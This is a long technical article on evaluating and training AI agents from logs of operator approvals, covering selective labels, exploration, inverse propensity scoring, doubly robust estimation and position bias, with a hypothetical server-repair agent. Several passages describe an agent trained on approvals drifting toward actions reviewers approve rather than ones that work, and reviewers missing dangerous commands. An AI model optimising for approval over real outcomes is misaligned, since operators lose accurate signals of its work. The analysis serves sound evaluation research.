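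Medical researchers have studied a similar problem since at least 1983 under the name *verification bias*, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Only patients who get the definitive test have a confirmed diagnosis, and doctors choose whom to test. Lenders face the problem too, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit-scoring algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants.

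For an agent, selective labels matter most when a developer plans to remove the reviewer. Suppose a colleague is moving the database on 30% of days. A restart solves 90% of incidents on normal days but only 20% on those days. Operators know about the move and block restarts while it is happening, but the log doesn't record why. Every restart that went ahead happened on a normal day, so the logged success rate is 90%. An agent that restarts servers without asking would succeed 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% of the time.

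### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, relies on some decision-makers allowing more cases than others. It starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker allowed, which have the most complete outcomes, and removes those that a model scores as riskiest. This shows how the model would have done at a stricter standard, without guessing any missing outcomes.

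In a hypothetical example, two operators each receive 1,000 randomly assigned repair proposals. The lenient operator allows 900 and the strict one 700. To compare a model with the strict operator, the developer takes the lenient operator's 900 repairs and removes the 200 that the model rates as most likely to fail.

| Who decides | Repairs allowed | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient operator | 900 | 135 |
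| Strict operator | 700 | 70 |
| Model applied to the lenient operator's 900 | 700 | 42 |

The model allows as many repairs as the strict operator, with 28 fewer failures. If the lenient operator would allow everything that the strict one allows, the 200 extra repairs it allows account for 65 failures, a rate of 32.5%. The 200 repairs that the model removed failed 93 times, or 46.5%, so the model was better at choosing which repairs to stop.

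These conclusions depend on the two operators receiving similar cases. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) could study bail in New York City this way because courts there assign cases to judges almost at random. Companies often give the hardest incidents to their most experienced engineers, who may also be the strictest, so a developer would have to randomise the assignment or compare only operators who share a queue. The operators must also affect the outcome only by allowing or blocking a repair. If the lenient operator quietly corrects mistakes before a repair runs, that operator's results no longer describe the agent's work.

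Contraction cannot show what would have happened to the 100 repairs that even the lenient operator blocked, and it assumes that the model would block them too. If the model would allow some of them, its advantage could disappear, but only if at least 28 of those failed. The failure rate across all the agent's proposals could be anywhere from 13.5%, if all 100 blocked repairs would have worked, to 23.5%, if none would have.

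When an operator approves almost everything, the approvals are poor evidence that the actions were right, but few outcomes are missing because nearly every action is carried out. Careless reviewers may therefore produce a more complete log of outcomes than careful reviewers, though they also let more harm through.

When every reviewer blocks the same kind of action, comparing reviewers does not help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail here, even when the data record everything the experts knew. One option is to treat the experts' agreement as a label and count any action they all reject as bad. That is reasonable for deleting a production database, but it would have labeled the heart-failure drug as bad if every clinician in the sample had lacked the skill to start it.

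Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions make it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It scores the model separately on patients with real outcomes and on those with only experts' guesses. A developer could do the same with blocked actions, although the experts' guesses may contain the same mistakes that led operators to block the actions.

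Without such additions, the data may support only a range of estimates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for cases where a judge sees facts that the records omit. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of being allowed.

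### When a suppressed action cannot recover

The filters do more harm when a developer retrains the agent on what passes through them. If the software then wrongly stops making a recommendation, as with the heart-failure drug, there are no responses to it that could reveal the mistake. Singh and colleagues call this result the *no-self-correction problem*.

In another of their examples, doctors at a clinic have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. They override the software's referrals, so it recommends fewer of them. Some patients who needed a specialist get worse, but nothing in the records connects their decline to a missing referral. Override rates are low, the value estimates are consistent, and the capability estimates have settled, so all the usual measures suggest that the software is working well.

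The invented server agent's override rate likewise falls from 16% to 2% as training removes the fixes, although its proposals solve fewer incidents. GitHub had a milder problem with acceptance rates. *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then began to optimize for how much accepted code users kept as well.

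Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. Their proof uses a large group with 90% of people and a small group with 10%. In lending terms, everyone in both groups would repay a loan. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and a limit $B$. It predicts a repayment probability of $\sigma(\theta)$ for the small group and $\sigma(-\theta)$ for the large one, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so raising one prediction lowers the other.

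With data on all applicants, the best setting is $\theta=0$, which gives both groups a repayment probability of 50%. But a lender who starts with any $\theta$ above 0 accepts only the small group. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ up to its limit $B$. If $B=5$, the model predicts repayment with 99.3% probability for the small group and 0.7% for the large one. The lender sees every loan repaid, but turns away 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

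A model with only one adjustable number is artificial. If a model estimated each group separately, good results from the small group would not lower its prediction for the large one. But it would still have no data on the large group, so it could not correct a bad initial estimate.

### Proposing disfavoured actions at random

The usual remedy is *exploration*. In a small, random share of cases, the agent proposes an action it currently disfavours, so that it keeps collecting evidence about that action. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally bringing back low-rated recommendations and monitoring those the software no longer makes.

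A small random share of incidents can be enough. Suppose the server agent now proposes only patches, and the developer has it propose a fix in a random 2% of 10,000 incidents. Operators approve about 140 of the 200 fixes. If 90% of those work, the typical error in the estimated success rate is 2.5 percentage points, far less than the 30-point difference between fixes and patches. Operators override about 56 more proposals than if the agent had proposed only patches, but the agent also solves about eight more incidents, because fixes work more often than patches.

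The experiment would do more harm if the agent had been right to drop the action. If the disfavoured repair worked only 20% of the time and operators still approved 70% of the proposals, the same experiment would leave about 90 more incidents unsolved. Zhuang and colleagues note the same problem in search engines that learn by slightly changing the results people see. Some users get worse results, which has limited how widely companies use such methods.

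Exploration supplies missing data, but the developer still has to choose what to measure. If the reward is approval, the agent goes back to patches, because operators approved only 70% of the 200 fixes. It returns to proposing fixes only if the developer measures outcomes instead. Even then, outcomes exist only for the fixes that operators approved, which may have been the simpler ones.

Random trials are a poor choice for actions that could do serious damage. If 200 trials of a command cause no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a disaster. If the true rate is one in 1,000, those trials would cause about three disasters on average. Asking an operator first offers limited protection, since Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands.

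Singh and colleagues suggest checking low-rated recommendations against past cases and clinical guidelines, which puts no patient at risk. However, past cases include results only for treatments that doctors chose, so this check has the same selective labels problem.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that needs no trials. For each case without an outcome, the developer supplies a lowest and a highest plausible probability of success, $l$ and $u$, and trains the model to do well even if the truth is the least favourable value in that range. This discourages confident predictions about cases nobody has tried. The possible distance from a model trained on complete data is at most proportional to

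$$E[(1-o)(u-l)],$$

the average width of the range, counting scored cases as zero. If 40% of cases lack an outcome and nothing is known about them, this is 0.4. If the developer can narrow every range to 0.3, it falls to 0.12. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as training with every outcome known. But the ranges have to come from knowledge outside the missing outcomes, and the guarantee fails if the true probabilities lie outside them.

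## Reweighting logged data to evaluate other actions

An agent that explores in 2% of incidents takes its favoured action in the other 98%, so its log holds far more evidence about that action than about any alternative. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) corrects for this by weighting each recorded case by one over its propensity, the probability that the agent gave to the action it took. A developer can then use one agent's log to estimate how operators would respond to a different agent, without deploying the new agent.

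Reweighting comes from survey statistics. A pollster who interviews one in ten city residents and one in a hundred rural residents must count each rural answer ten times as heavily to describe the whole country. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson and applies it to the logs of systems that choose actions, such as which advertisement to show. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) develops a way to train new policies with it.

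### Why the weights work

Let $\pi$ be the policy the developer wants to evaluate and $\pi_0$ the logging policy. As before, $r(a)$ is the response that action $a$ would get. The value of the new policy is the average response it would earn,

$$V(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(a)\Big],$$

and the IPS estimate from $n$ records is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}.$$

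A weight of 3 means the new agent would take the action three times as often as the old one in the same situation.

An estimate is unbiased if its average, over all the logs the old agent could have produced, equals the true value. To prove this for IPS, take one record with context $x$. The old agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so the average of $w\,r$ is

$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)}\,E[r\mid x,a].$$

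If the recorded propensity $p$ is the true probability $\pi_0$, the two cancel:

$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,E[r\mid x,a].$$

The last factor is the average response in cases where the agent chose $a$. If no hidden confounder influenced both the choice and the response, those cases are typical of all cases with context $x$, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,E[r(a)\mid x].$$

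This still leaves out the actions that the old agent never took. Under the support condition the new agent never takes them either, so they would add nothing and the sum can run over all actions:

$$\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x)\,E[r(a)\mid x].$$

Averaging over contexts gives $V(\pi)$, provided the new agent will face the same mix of incidents.

An agent that decides using only the recorded context and a random draw satisfies the confounder condition by design and can record its own propensities. Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* that the propensity in search engines is often the chance that a user looked at a result, which developers have to estimate from a model of user behaviour.

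### Reweighting the patch and the fix

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 server incidents, the agent proposed the quick patch with probability 0.9 and the root-cause fix with probability 0.1. Operators approved 882 of its 900 patch proposals and 70 of its 100 fix proposals. The overall approval rate of 95.2% mostly reflects approvals of the patch.

For an agent that always proposes the patch, each patch record has a weight of 1/0.9 and each fix record a weight of 0. For an agent that always proposes the fix, each fix record has a weight of 1/0.1. The estimates are

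$$\frac{882/0.9}{1{,}000}=98\%\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{70/0.1}{1{,}000}=70\%.$$

Dividing approvals by proposals would give the same answers here. The weights become necessary when the agent's choice depends on the incident. Suppose half of the incidents are simple and half complicated, and operators approve 90% of fixes in the simple ones and 50% in the complicated ones. If the agent proposes a fix in 18% of simple incidents and 2% of complicated ones, the log again contains 100 fixes, but operators approve 86 of them. That rate is too high because the agent mostly proposed fixes in simple incidents. IPS gives (81/0.18 + 5/0.02)/1,000 = 70%, the rate at which operators would approve fixes across all incidents.

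The estimates are now right, but they still rank the worse action higher, so a developer who chooses by them will deploy an agent that only patches. The same weights can instead be applied to outcomes, meaning the incidents that each proposal solved. The calculation again assumes that an approved patch works 60% of the time, an approved fix works 90% of the time and an override leaves the incident unsolved.

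| Proposal | Records | Weight | Approvals | Estimated approval rate | Incidents solved | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 900 | 1.11 | 882 | **98%** | 529 | 58.8% |
| Fix | 100 | 10 | 70 | 70% | 63 | **63%** |

The ranking reverses because the fix solves more incidents even though operators reject 30% of the proposals. Reweighting approvals corrects for how often the agent tried each repair, but not for the long review that causes those rejections.

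### What clipping gives up

IPS estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. With 1,000 incidents, the fix's estimated approval rate has a typical error of 8.1 percentage points, because each approval counts ten times. If the agent had proposed fixes with probability 0.01, the typical error would be 26 points.

*Clipping* caps every weight at a number $M$. Lowering $M$ reduces the variance and increases the bias. The bias affects actions the old agent rarely took, and when responses are never negative, it can only lower their estimates. With $M=5$, the patch's estimated approval rate stays at 98% while the fix's drops from 70% to 35%.

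Clipping can also reverse a correct ranking. When the cap $M$ is below 10, the fix's estimated success rate is $63M/1{,}000$, which is lower than the patch's 58.8% if $M$ is under about 9.3. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest choosing $M$ by validation or, as a rule of thumb, using the largest propensity divided by the smallest. Here that gives 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is slightly too low to keep the fix ranked first.

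They also recommend penalising uncertainty. Instead of choosing the policy with the highest estimate, their method chooses the one with the highest

$$\hat V-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(w\,r)}{n}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This guards against a policy that looks good because a few heavily weighted cases happened to go well, but it favours policies that resemble the old one. With $\lambda=1$ and no clipping, the penalised success rate is 57.0% for the patch and 55.3% for the fix, so the agent would keep patching. With 10,000 incidents, the figures are 58.2% and 60.6%, and the fix wins. The caution is reasonable in this case, since a difference of four points in the smaller log could easily be chance.

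### Self-normalisation and propensity overfitting

*Self-normalisation* divides the weighted responses by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the agent happens to propose 110 fixes instead of 100 and operators approve 77, IPS estimates an approval rate of 77%, while self-normalisation gives 70%. If the agent happens to propose 920 patches and operators approve 902, IPS gives an impossible 100.2%. The self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the observed responses. It is generally biased in small logs, but the error disappears as the log grows.

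The method matters more in training, where a policy can raise its estimated reward by exploiting the weights. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this *propensity overfitting* and illustrate it with $k$ contexts and $k$ actions. The logging policy picks actions at random. The right action gives a reward of 2 and every other action gives 1. If each context appears once in the log, a policy that always picks the logged action gets an IPS estimate of at least $k$. With 100 actions, the estimate is at least 100, although no policy can get a reward above 2. Self-normalisation keeps the estimate between 1 and 2.

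### Adding a model of the responses

A developer could instead train a model $\hat r(x,a)$ to predict the response to any action and average its predictions for the new policy. This *direct method* has little variance, but a poor model produces a biased estimate. The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses IPS to correct their errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

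Statisticians had used the technique since the 1970s, and Dudík and colleagues applied it to evaluating and training policies. They proved that, for a new policy that always takes the same action in a given context, the bias is the average product of two errors, $E[\Delta\delta]$, so it is zero if either error is zero. Here $\Delta$ is the model's error for that action, and $\delta=1-\pi_0/p$ is the relative error in the recorded propensity.

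Suppose the model predicts that operators approve 80% of fixes when the true rate is 70%, and the developer has recorded a propensity of 0.125 when the true one is 0.1. The model alone is 10 points too high and IPS is 14 points too low, but the doubly robust estimate is only 2 points too high (0.10 × 0.2, where 0.2 is $\delta$). The two errors can also make each other worse. If the recorded propensity were 0.02, $\delta$ would be −4 and the doubly robust estimate would be 40 points too low, much worse than the model alone.

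The next table compares the methods on the fix's approval rate, using 1,000 incidents and correct propensities.

| Method | Average estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always predicts 80% | 80% | None |
| IPS | 70% | 8.1 points |
| IPS with weights clipped at 5 | 35% | 4.0 points |
| Self-normalised IPS | 70% | 4.6 points |
| Doubly robust, with the same model | 70% | 4.7 points |

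Dudík and colleagues found a similar pattern on nine public classification datasets, after hiding all but one randomly chosen result for each example. The direct method had a large bias, and the doubly robust estimate had smaller errors than IPS. Those tests used exactly correct propensities, which favours IPS and the doubly robust method because both use them.

### Actions the old agent never took

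If the old agent never took an action, the log contains nothing to reweight. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the bias of IPS is then

$$-E\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,E[r(a)\mid x]\Big].$$

IPS counts the reward from untried actions as zero, so its estimate is too low by the amount the new policy would earn from them. If the server log contains only patches, IPS estimates a 49% approval rate for an agent that proposes each of the two repairs half the time, when the true rate is 84%. More records from the same agent do not reduce this error, as *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) also notes.

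Reweighting counts untried actions as zero, so how good they look depends on how the developer scores responses. If an approval earns 1 and an override 0, untried actions look as bad as overrides. If an approval earns 0 and an override −1, they look as good as approvals, and training can push the agent towards actions that no operator has judged. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a developer with unlimited data might still choose a policy with a true reward of −0.7 over one with −0.1, because the worse policy spends 60% of its choices on untried actions. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore recommend a scale on which the worst possible response scores zero.

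Self-normalisation gives a different wrong answer, 98%, for the agent that proposes each repair half the time, as if operators would approve fixes as often as patches. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that training on this estimate can reward a policy for moving away from the data. The problem is visible in the weights, which should average 1 but here average 0.5 because half of the new agent's choices have no support.

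Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Forbid every untried action. This is safe, but the server agent could then never propose a fix.
- Use a model to predict the missing responses. The result is only as good as the predictions.
- Limit how often the new policy may choose untried actions. They found this particularly effective, and it needs less computation than forbidding those actions outright.

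### Translation systems that always show their best guess

An agent that always takes its top-rated action has a propensity of 1 for that action and 0 for every other action. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that such a deterministic log can prevent a learner from finding the best policy, no matter how much data it has.

Machine translation researchers met this problem long before developers trained agents on operators' responses. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 Heidelberg University post by Stefan Riezler, explains that commercial services avoid experiments because experimenting would mean showing users worse translations. Each user sees only the translation the system ranks highest, and the service counts it as positive feedback when the user copies that translation unchanged and as negative feedback when the user edits it.

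Without useful propensities, a developer might train the model to maximise the average reward in the log, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each logged translation. Suppose two translations of different sentences have rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, and the model gives them probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. The objective

$$\frac{0.9q_1+0.2q_2}{2}$$

is largest when both probabilities are 1, so the model learns the bad translation as thoroughly as the good one. Lawrence and Riezler's solution was to divide by $q_1+q_2$ instead of 2. The objective is then largest when $q_2=0$, and the model drops the bad translation. They tested the method with real human feedback on semantic parsing, which converts questions into formal queries.

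This makes learning from the log possible, but it does not show what users would think of a translation unlike any in the log. To estimate that, Riezler's group trained a model of the responses on ratings of just 800 translations. Using the model improved a translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

### Weights multiply over long tasks

A patch or a fix is one decision, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a single task. The weight of the whole task is the product of the ratios at every step,

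$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about 38. A ratio of 0.8 gives about 0.01. A few tasks can therefore dominate the estimate even when the two agents differ little at each step.

The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

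which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes as the number of records that effectively contribute to the estimate. Suppose the old agent chooses between two options with equal probability at each step, and the new agent chooses the first 60% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average square is 1.04, so the effective share of the log is $1/1.04^T$.

| Steps in each task | Effective sample size from 10,000 tasks |
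|---|---|
| 1 | 9,615 |
| 20 | 4,564 |
| 100 | 198 |
| 200 | 4 |

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate when the effective share is below 1%. For these two agents, the share would fall below that threshold at 118 steps.

Real policies can differ much more. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) compared treatments selected with the help of a language model against the records of 500 patients. After clipping, which affected 47% of the ratios at individual steps, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried about two thirds of the total weight. Lee et al. report the effective sample size as a diagnostic and note that it does not apply directly to their main estimate, which uses a fitted model of the outcomes.

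### What is different about language-model agents

Propensities are easy to record for language models because the software that runs them can return the probability of every token it generates. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, warn that training software may compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The log therefore needs to include the probabilities computed during generation.

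Comparable cases are much harder to find when actions are long texts. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 1,000-token action has a probability of about $2\times10^{-46}$, so the same text will almost certainly never recur. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) remains unbiased in theory, but hardly any logged text will be typical of what a new agent would write.

One solution is to group similar texts. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this for systems that choose among many prompts to generate personalised sentences. The method also uses a response to one sentence as evidence about similar sentences, but gives it less weight. It estimates a group's propensity by sampling repeatedly from the old system and measuring how often a similar sentence appears. A new sentence has support if the old system sometimes produced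 one like it.

This assumes that similar texts get similar responses, which is reasonable for the film descriptions in the experiments. The assumption is risky for commands, since a command to delete a test database may differ by one word from one to delete the production database.

The strongest evidence against simple reweighting for agents comes from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They used logs from one agent to evaluate others on four benchmarks, including online shopping and simulated household tasks. The weights of whole tasks spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They created agents of different quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of each agent's actions with random ones. They then scored how well each method ranked these versions, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a perfectly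 reversed one.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| IPS | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.48 |
| Simulator learned from the log | 0.82 |

All three reweighting methods had access to the old agent's true token probabilities, so poor records cannot explain the failures. Even the 0.48 is inflated, because some of it comes from ties that arose when weights became too small for the computer to represent. The simulator needs no weights because it predicts what the environment would do next and lets the new agent act in the simulation.

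These rankings are still weak evidence for the simulator. Most cover only five versions of one agent, and a good ranking does not mean the estimated scores are accurate. The benchmarks also score results automatically, so they do not test whether a simulator can predict operators' decisions, which it would have to do to estimate approvals.

### Training on data from an older model

Training on a log has the same difficulty, because each update moves the model further from the version that produced the data. Weighting whole sequences targets the right objective, but the weights can vary enormously on long tasks. Han and Hu describe the common alternative, which gives each token its own ratio. These ratios are more stable, but they correct only for the next choice, not for how the agent reached that point. If the old server agent rarely read the error logs, the data will contain few decisions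 made after reading them, and token-level weights will not make up for that.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that multiplies the ratios up to the current token and ignores later ones. This corrects for the path so far with less variance than a weight for the whole sequence, although the product still grows with the length of the path. Developers of large models also limit the problem directly. *GLM-5* (2026) describes clipping token ratios when training the model on coding and search tasks. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that records which model version generated each token and uses the share of recent tokens to control how much old data enters training.

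Even token-level weights quickly stop working. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effective sample size for a small model fell below half of the batch after about 11 training steps, when the new model's probability for a logged token was typically about 14% lower than the old one's. The weighted updates became increasingly inaccurate from then on.

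### Why Cursor prefers fresh data

If the model in training is the one whose actions users saw, every ratio is 1. Their product is then 1 for a task of any length, and every record counts fully. This is the statistical advantage of Cursor's five-hour cycle. In simulated training too, the team's main strategy for stability is to keep the data close to the current model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Machines that run the model can load new weights in the middle of a task, so the later tokens come from a more recent version.

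Fresh data also shows when a change has gone far enough. Suppose users of an old model preferred its shorter answers. Training on a log of those preferences makes the model's answers shorter, but once they are shorter than any in the log, the log cannot show that they have become too short. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to avoid old data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) provides independent evidence that old data also slows learning. Models training on mathematical problems improved more slowly at first when the system admitted older data.

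*To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) compared search ranking methods that reweight old clicks with methods that keep changing the results and learn from new clicks. Reweighting could produce the best rankings when clicks had little bias or noise. The interactive methods worked better when clicks were biased and noisy, but they need control over what users see.

Training an agent only on fresh data has another drawback, because approvals arrive quickly but outcomes may not. If Cursor releases a new version every five hours, a failure that appears after four days concerns a model about 19 versions old. The developer must then discard that outcome or reweight it, which is difficult for long tasks. A developer who uses only fresh data will therefore tend to train on approvals. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback,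 because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help when the fault is visible in the result, but not when, for example, a patched server runs normally for four days before the errors return.

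## Position bias: how order and presentation change responses

Weighting by the agent's probabilities corrects for how often the agent tried an action, but not for how often anyone looked at it. *Position bias* is the error that arises when a response to an item depends on where or when the item appears. Researchers know it best from search results.

The usual way to describe it is the *examination model*. It assumes that a person accepts an item only if they examine it and judge it good. It also assumes that the chance of examination depends only on the item's position $k$, and that the judgement does not depend on the position at all. Then

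$$P(\text{acceptance}\mid a,k)=\theta_k\,\gamma_a,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the examination rate of position $k$ and $\gamma_a$ is the probability that someone who examines item $a$ judges it good.

Suppose a server agent lists two repairs for each incident. Operators always look at the first one, which is mediocre, and accept it 50% of the time. They would accept the second one 90% of the time if they looked at it, but only 40% look that far, so they accept it 36% of the time. Raw acceptance rates therefore favour the mediocre repair. Dividing each rate by its examination rate gives 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the first repair and 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 for the second, which correctly ranks the second higher. This is inverse propensity scoring again, except that the propensity is now the chance that an operator looked.

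The examination rate doesn't have to be exact, because any estimate below 72% for the second position would put the good repair ahead. But dividing by this rate magnifies noise. With 1,000 incidents, the typical error in the 36% is 1.5 percentage points before the division and 3.8 after it. The result is still an estimate of what operators would accept, which may not be the repair that works.

### Lists of proposals, long diffs and late prompts

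An agent's list of proposals is the closest match to a page of search results. A long diff, the display of all the changes an agent has made to a set of files, is a worse match. A search result that nobody examines gets no click, but an operator who approves a whole diff also approves the files they never opened. If operators pass every file they do not examine, the probability that a file passes is

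$$\theta\gamma+(1-\theta)=1-\theta(1-\gamma),$$

so neglected files look better than they are. The examination model fits objections instead, which occur with probability $\theta(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose operators would object to 10% of the files at the top of a diff and 30% of those at the bottom if they examined every file, but they examine only 95% of the top files and 20% of the bottom ones. They then object to 9.5% of the top files and 6% of the bottom ones, so the bottom files look better even though they are worse. Dividing each objection rate by the matching examination rate gives the correct 10% and 30%. This correction requires a log that links each objection to a file, which review comments provide but a single approval of the whole diff does not.

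Operators' vigilance falls as prompts accumulate, so prompts late in a session get less attention, like results far down a search page. A search engine can reorder its results freely, but an agent cannot ask to deploy a change before writing it. Late actions also tend to differ in kind from early ones, so a difference between early and late approval rates reflects both the operator's attention and the content of the actions.

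### Estimating how often people look

When an operator does not accept a proposal, the log does not show whether they disliked it or never saw it. One remedy is to swap items at random. In some cases, the software exchanges the item in first place with the one in position $k$, and the developer compares how often people accept the original top item in each place. Because the swaps are random, the item's average quality $\bar\gamma$ is the same in both places and cancels:

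$$\frac{\text{acceptance rate in position }k}{\text{acceptance rate in position }1}=\frac{\theta_k\,\bar\gamma}{\theta_1\,\bar\gamma}=\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_1}.$$

If operators accept the agent's highest-rated repair 75% of the time when it is listed first and 30% of the time when it is listed second, the estimated examination rate for second place is 0.4 times that for first. This ratio is enough to correct the ranking for position, because scaling every examination rate by the same number does not change the order of the items.

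Swaps make the product worse for the people who see them, especially when a poor item moves to the top. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, avoid this problem by using variation in rankings that already exists. Companies often run several versions of a ranking system that put the same item in different positions. If cases are assigned to versions at random, which of those positions the item gets is also random.

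Suppose version A handles 750 of 1,000 incidents and lists the root-cause fix second, while version B handles the other 250 and lists it first. Operators accept the fix 270 times under version A and 225 times under version B. The acceptance rates are 36% and 90%, so the ratio is again 0.4. This comparison doesn't require any incident to occur twice, as long as the developer can work out where the other version would have put the fix.

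The versions must receive the same mix of cases. An A/B test ensures this by assigning cases at random. Successive releases meet this requirement only if users and tasks stay much the same, which is doubtful for coding agents if people give each better version harder work.

Two versions rarely move an item from first place to tenth, so Agarwal and colleagues combine many small moves into one estimate for the whole list. They report better estimates than earlier methods in two real systems, one of them Google Drive's search. In a shorter, earlier paper, *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims (2018) ran simulations and found larger errors when the two versions were very similar, because few items changed places. Errors also rose somewhat when the versions were very different, because many items dropped out of the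 top ten. In the same paper, examination rates can depend on context as well as position. An operator might read one proposal during an outage and all of them on a quiet afternoon, so a single rate for each position would be wrong in both situations.

### Accepting an option because it comes first

People who trust a ranking also accept wrong items near the top that they would have rejected lower down. This is *trust bias*, and it breaks the assumption that judgement does not depend on position. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, use a model with two more numbers for each position. Among people who examine an item in position $k$, a share $\epsilon_k^+$ accept it if it is good and a share $\epsilon_k^-$ accept it if it is not. If $\gamma_a$ is now the probability that item $a$ is truly good, the acceptance rate is

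$$\theta_k\big(\epsilon_k^+\gamma_a+\epsilon_k^-(1-\gamma_a)\big)=\alpha_k\gamma_a+\beta_k,$$

where $\beta_k=\theta_k\epsilon_k^-$ is the acceptance rate of a bad item in position $k$, and $\alpha_k=\theta_k\epsilon_k^+-\beta_k$ is how much higher the rate is for a good one. Such a relation, a multiplication followed by an addition, is called *affine*. Division can undo the multiplication but not the addition, which consists of acceptances that a bad item would also have received. The remedy is to subtract first:

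$$\hat\gamma_a=\frac{\text{acceptance rate}-\beta_k}{\alpha_k}.$$

Suppose that operators in the two-repair example accept every good repair they examine. They also accept 90% of the wrong repairs they examine first and 20% of those they examine second.

| | Mediocre repair, in first place | Good repair, in second place |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 50% | 90% |
| Examination rate | 100% | 40% |
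| Observed acceptance rate | 95% | 36.8% |
| Divided by the examination rate | **95%** | 92% |
| Affine correction | 50% | **90%** |

Division now ranks the wrong repair first. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that choosing other weights cannot solve the problem in general. Two equally good repairs should get equal scores, whichever comes first. If both are certainly right, operators accept the top one 2.5 times as often, so each of its acceptances should count 1/2.5 as much. If both are certainly wrong, operators accept the top one 11.25 times as often, so each should count 1/11.25 as much. No single weight suits both cases, and to choose between them a developer would already have to know whether the repairs are right, which is what the log is meant to help determine.

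The correction also changes how much a single response counts. In first place, an acceptance scores (1 − 0.9)/0.1 = 1 and a non-acceptance scores −0.9/0.1 = −9. The second score is larger in size because operators accept nearly everything in first place, so a refusal is strong evidence against the item. If operators accept right and wrong items equally often in some position, their responses there contain no information about quality, so $\alpha_k$ is zero and the correction is undefined.

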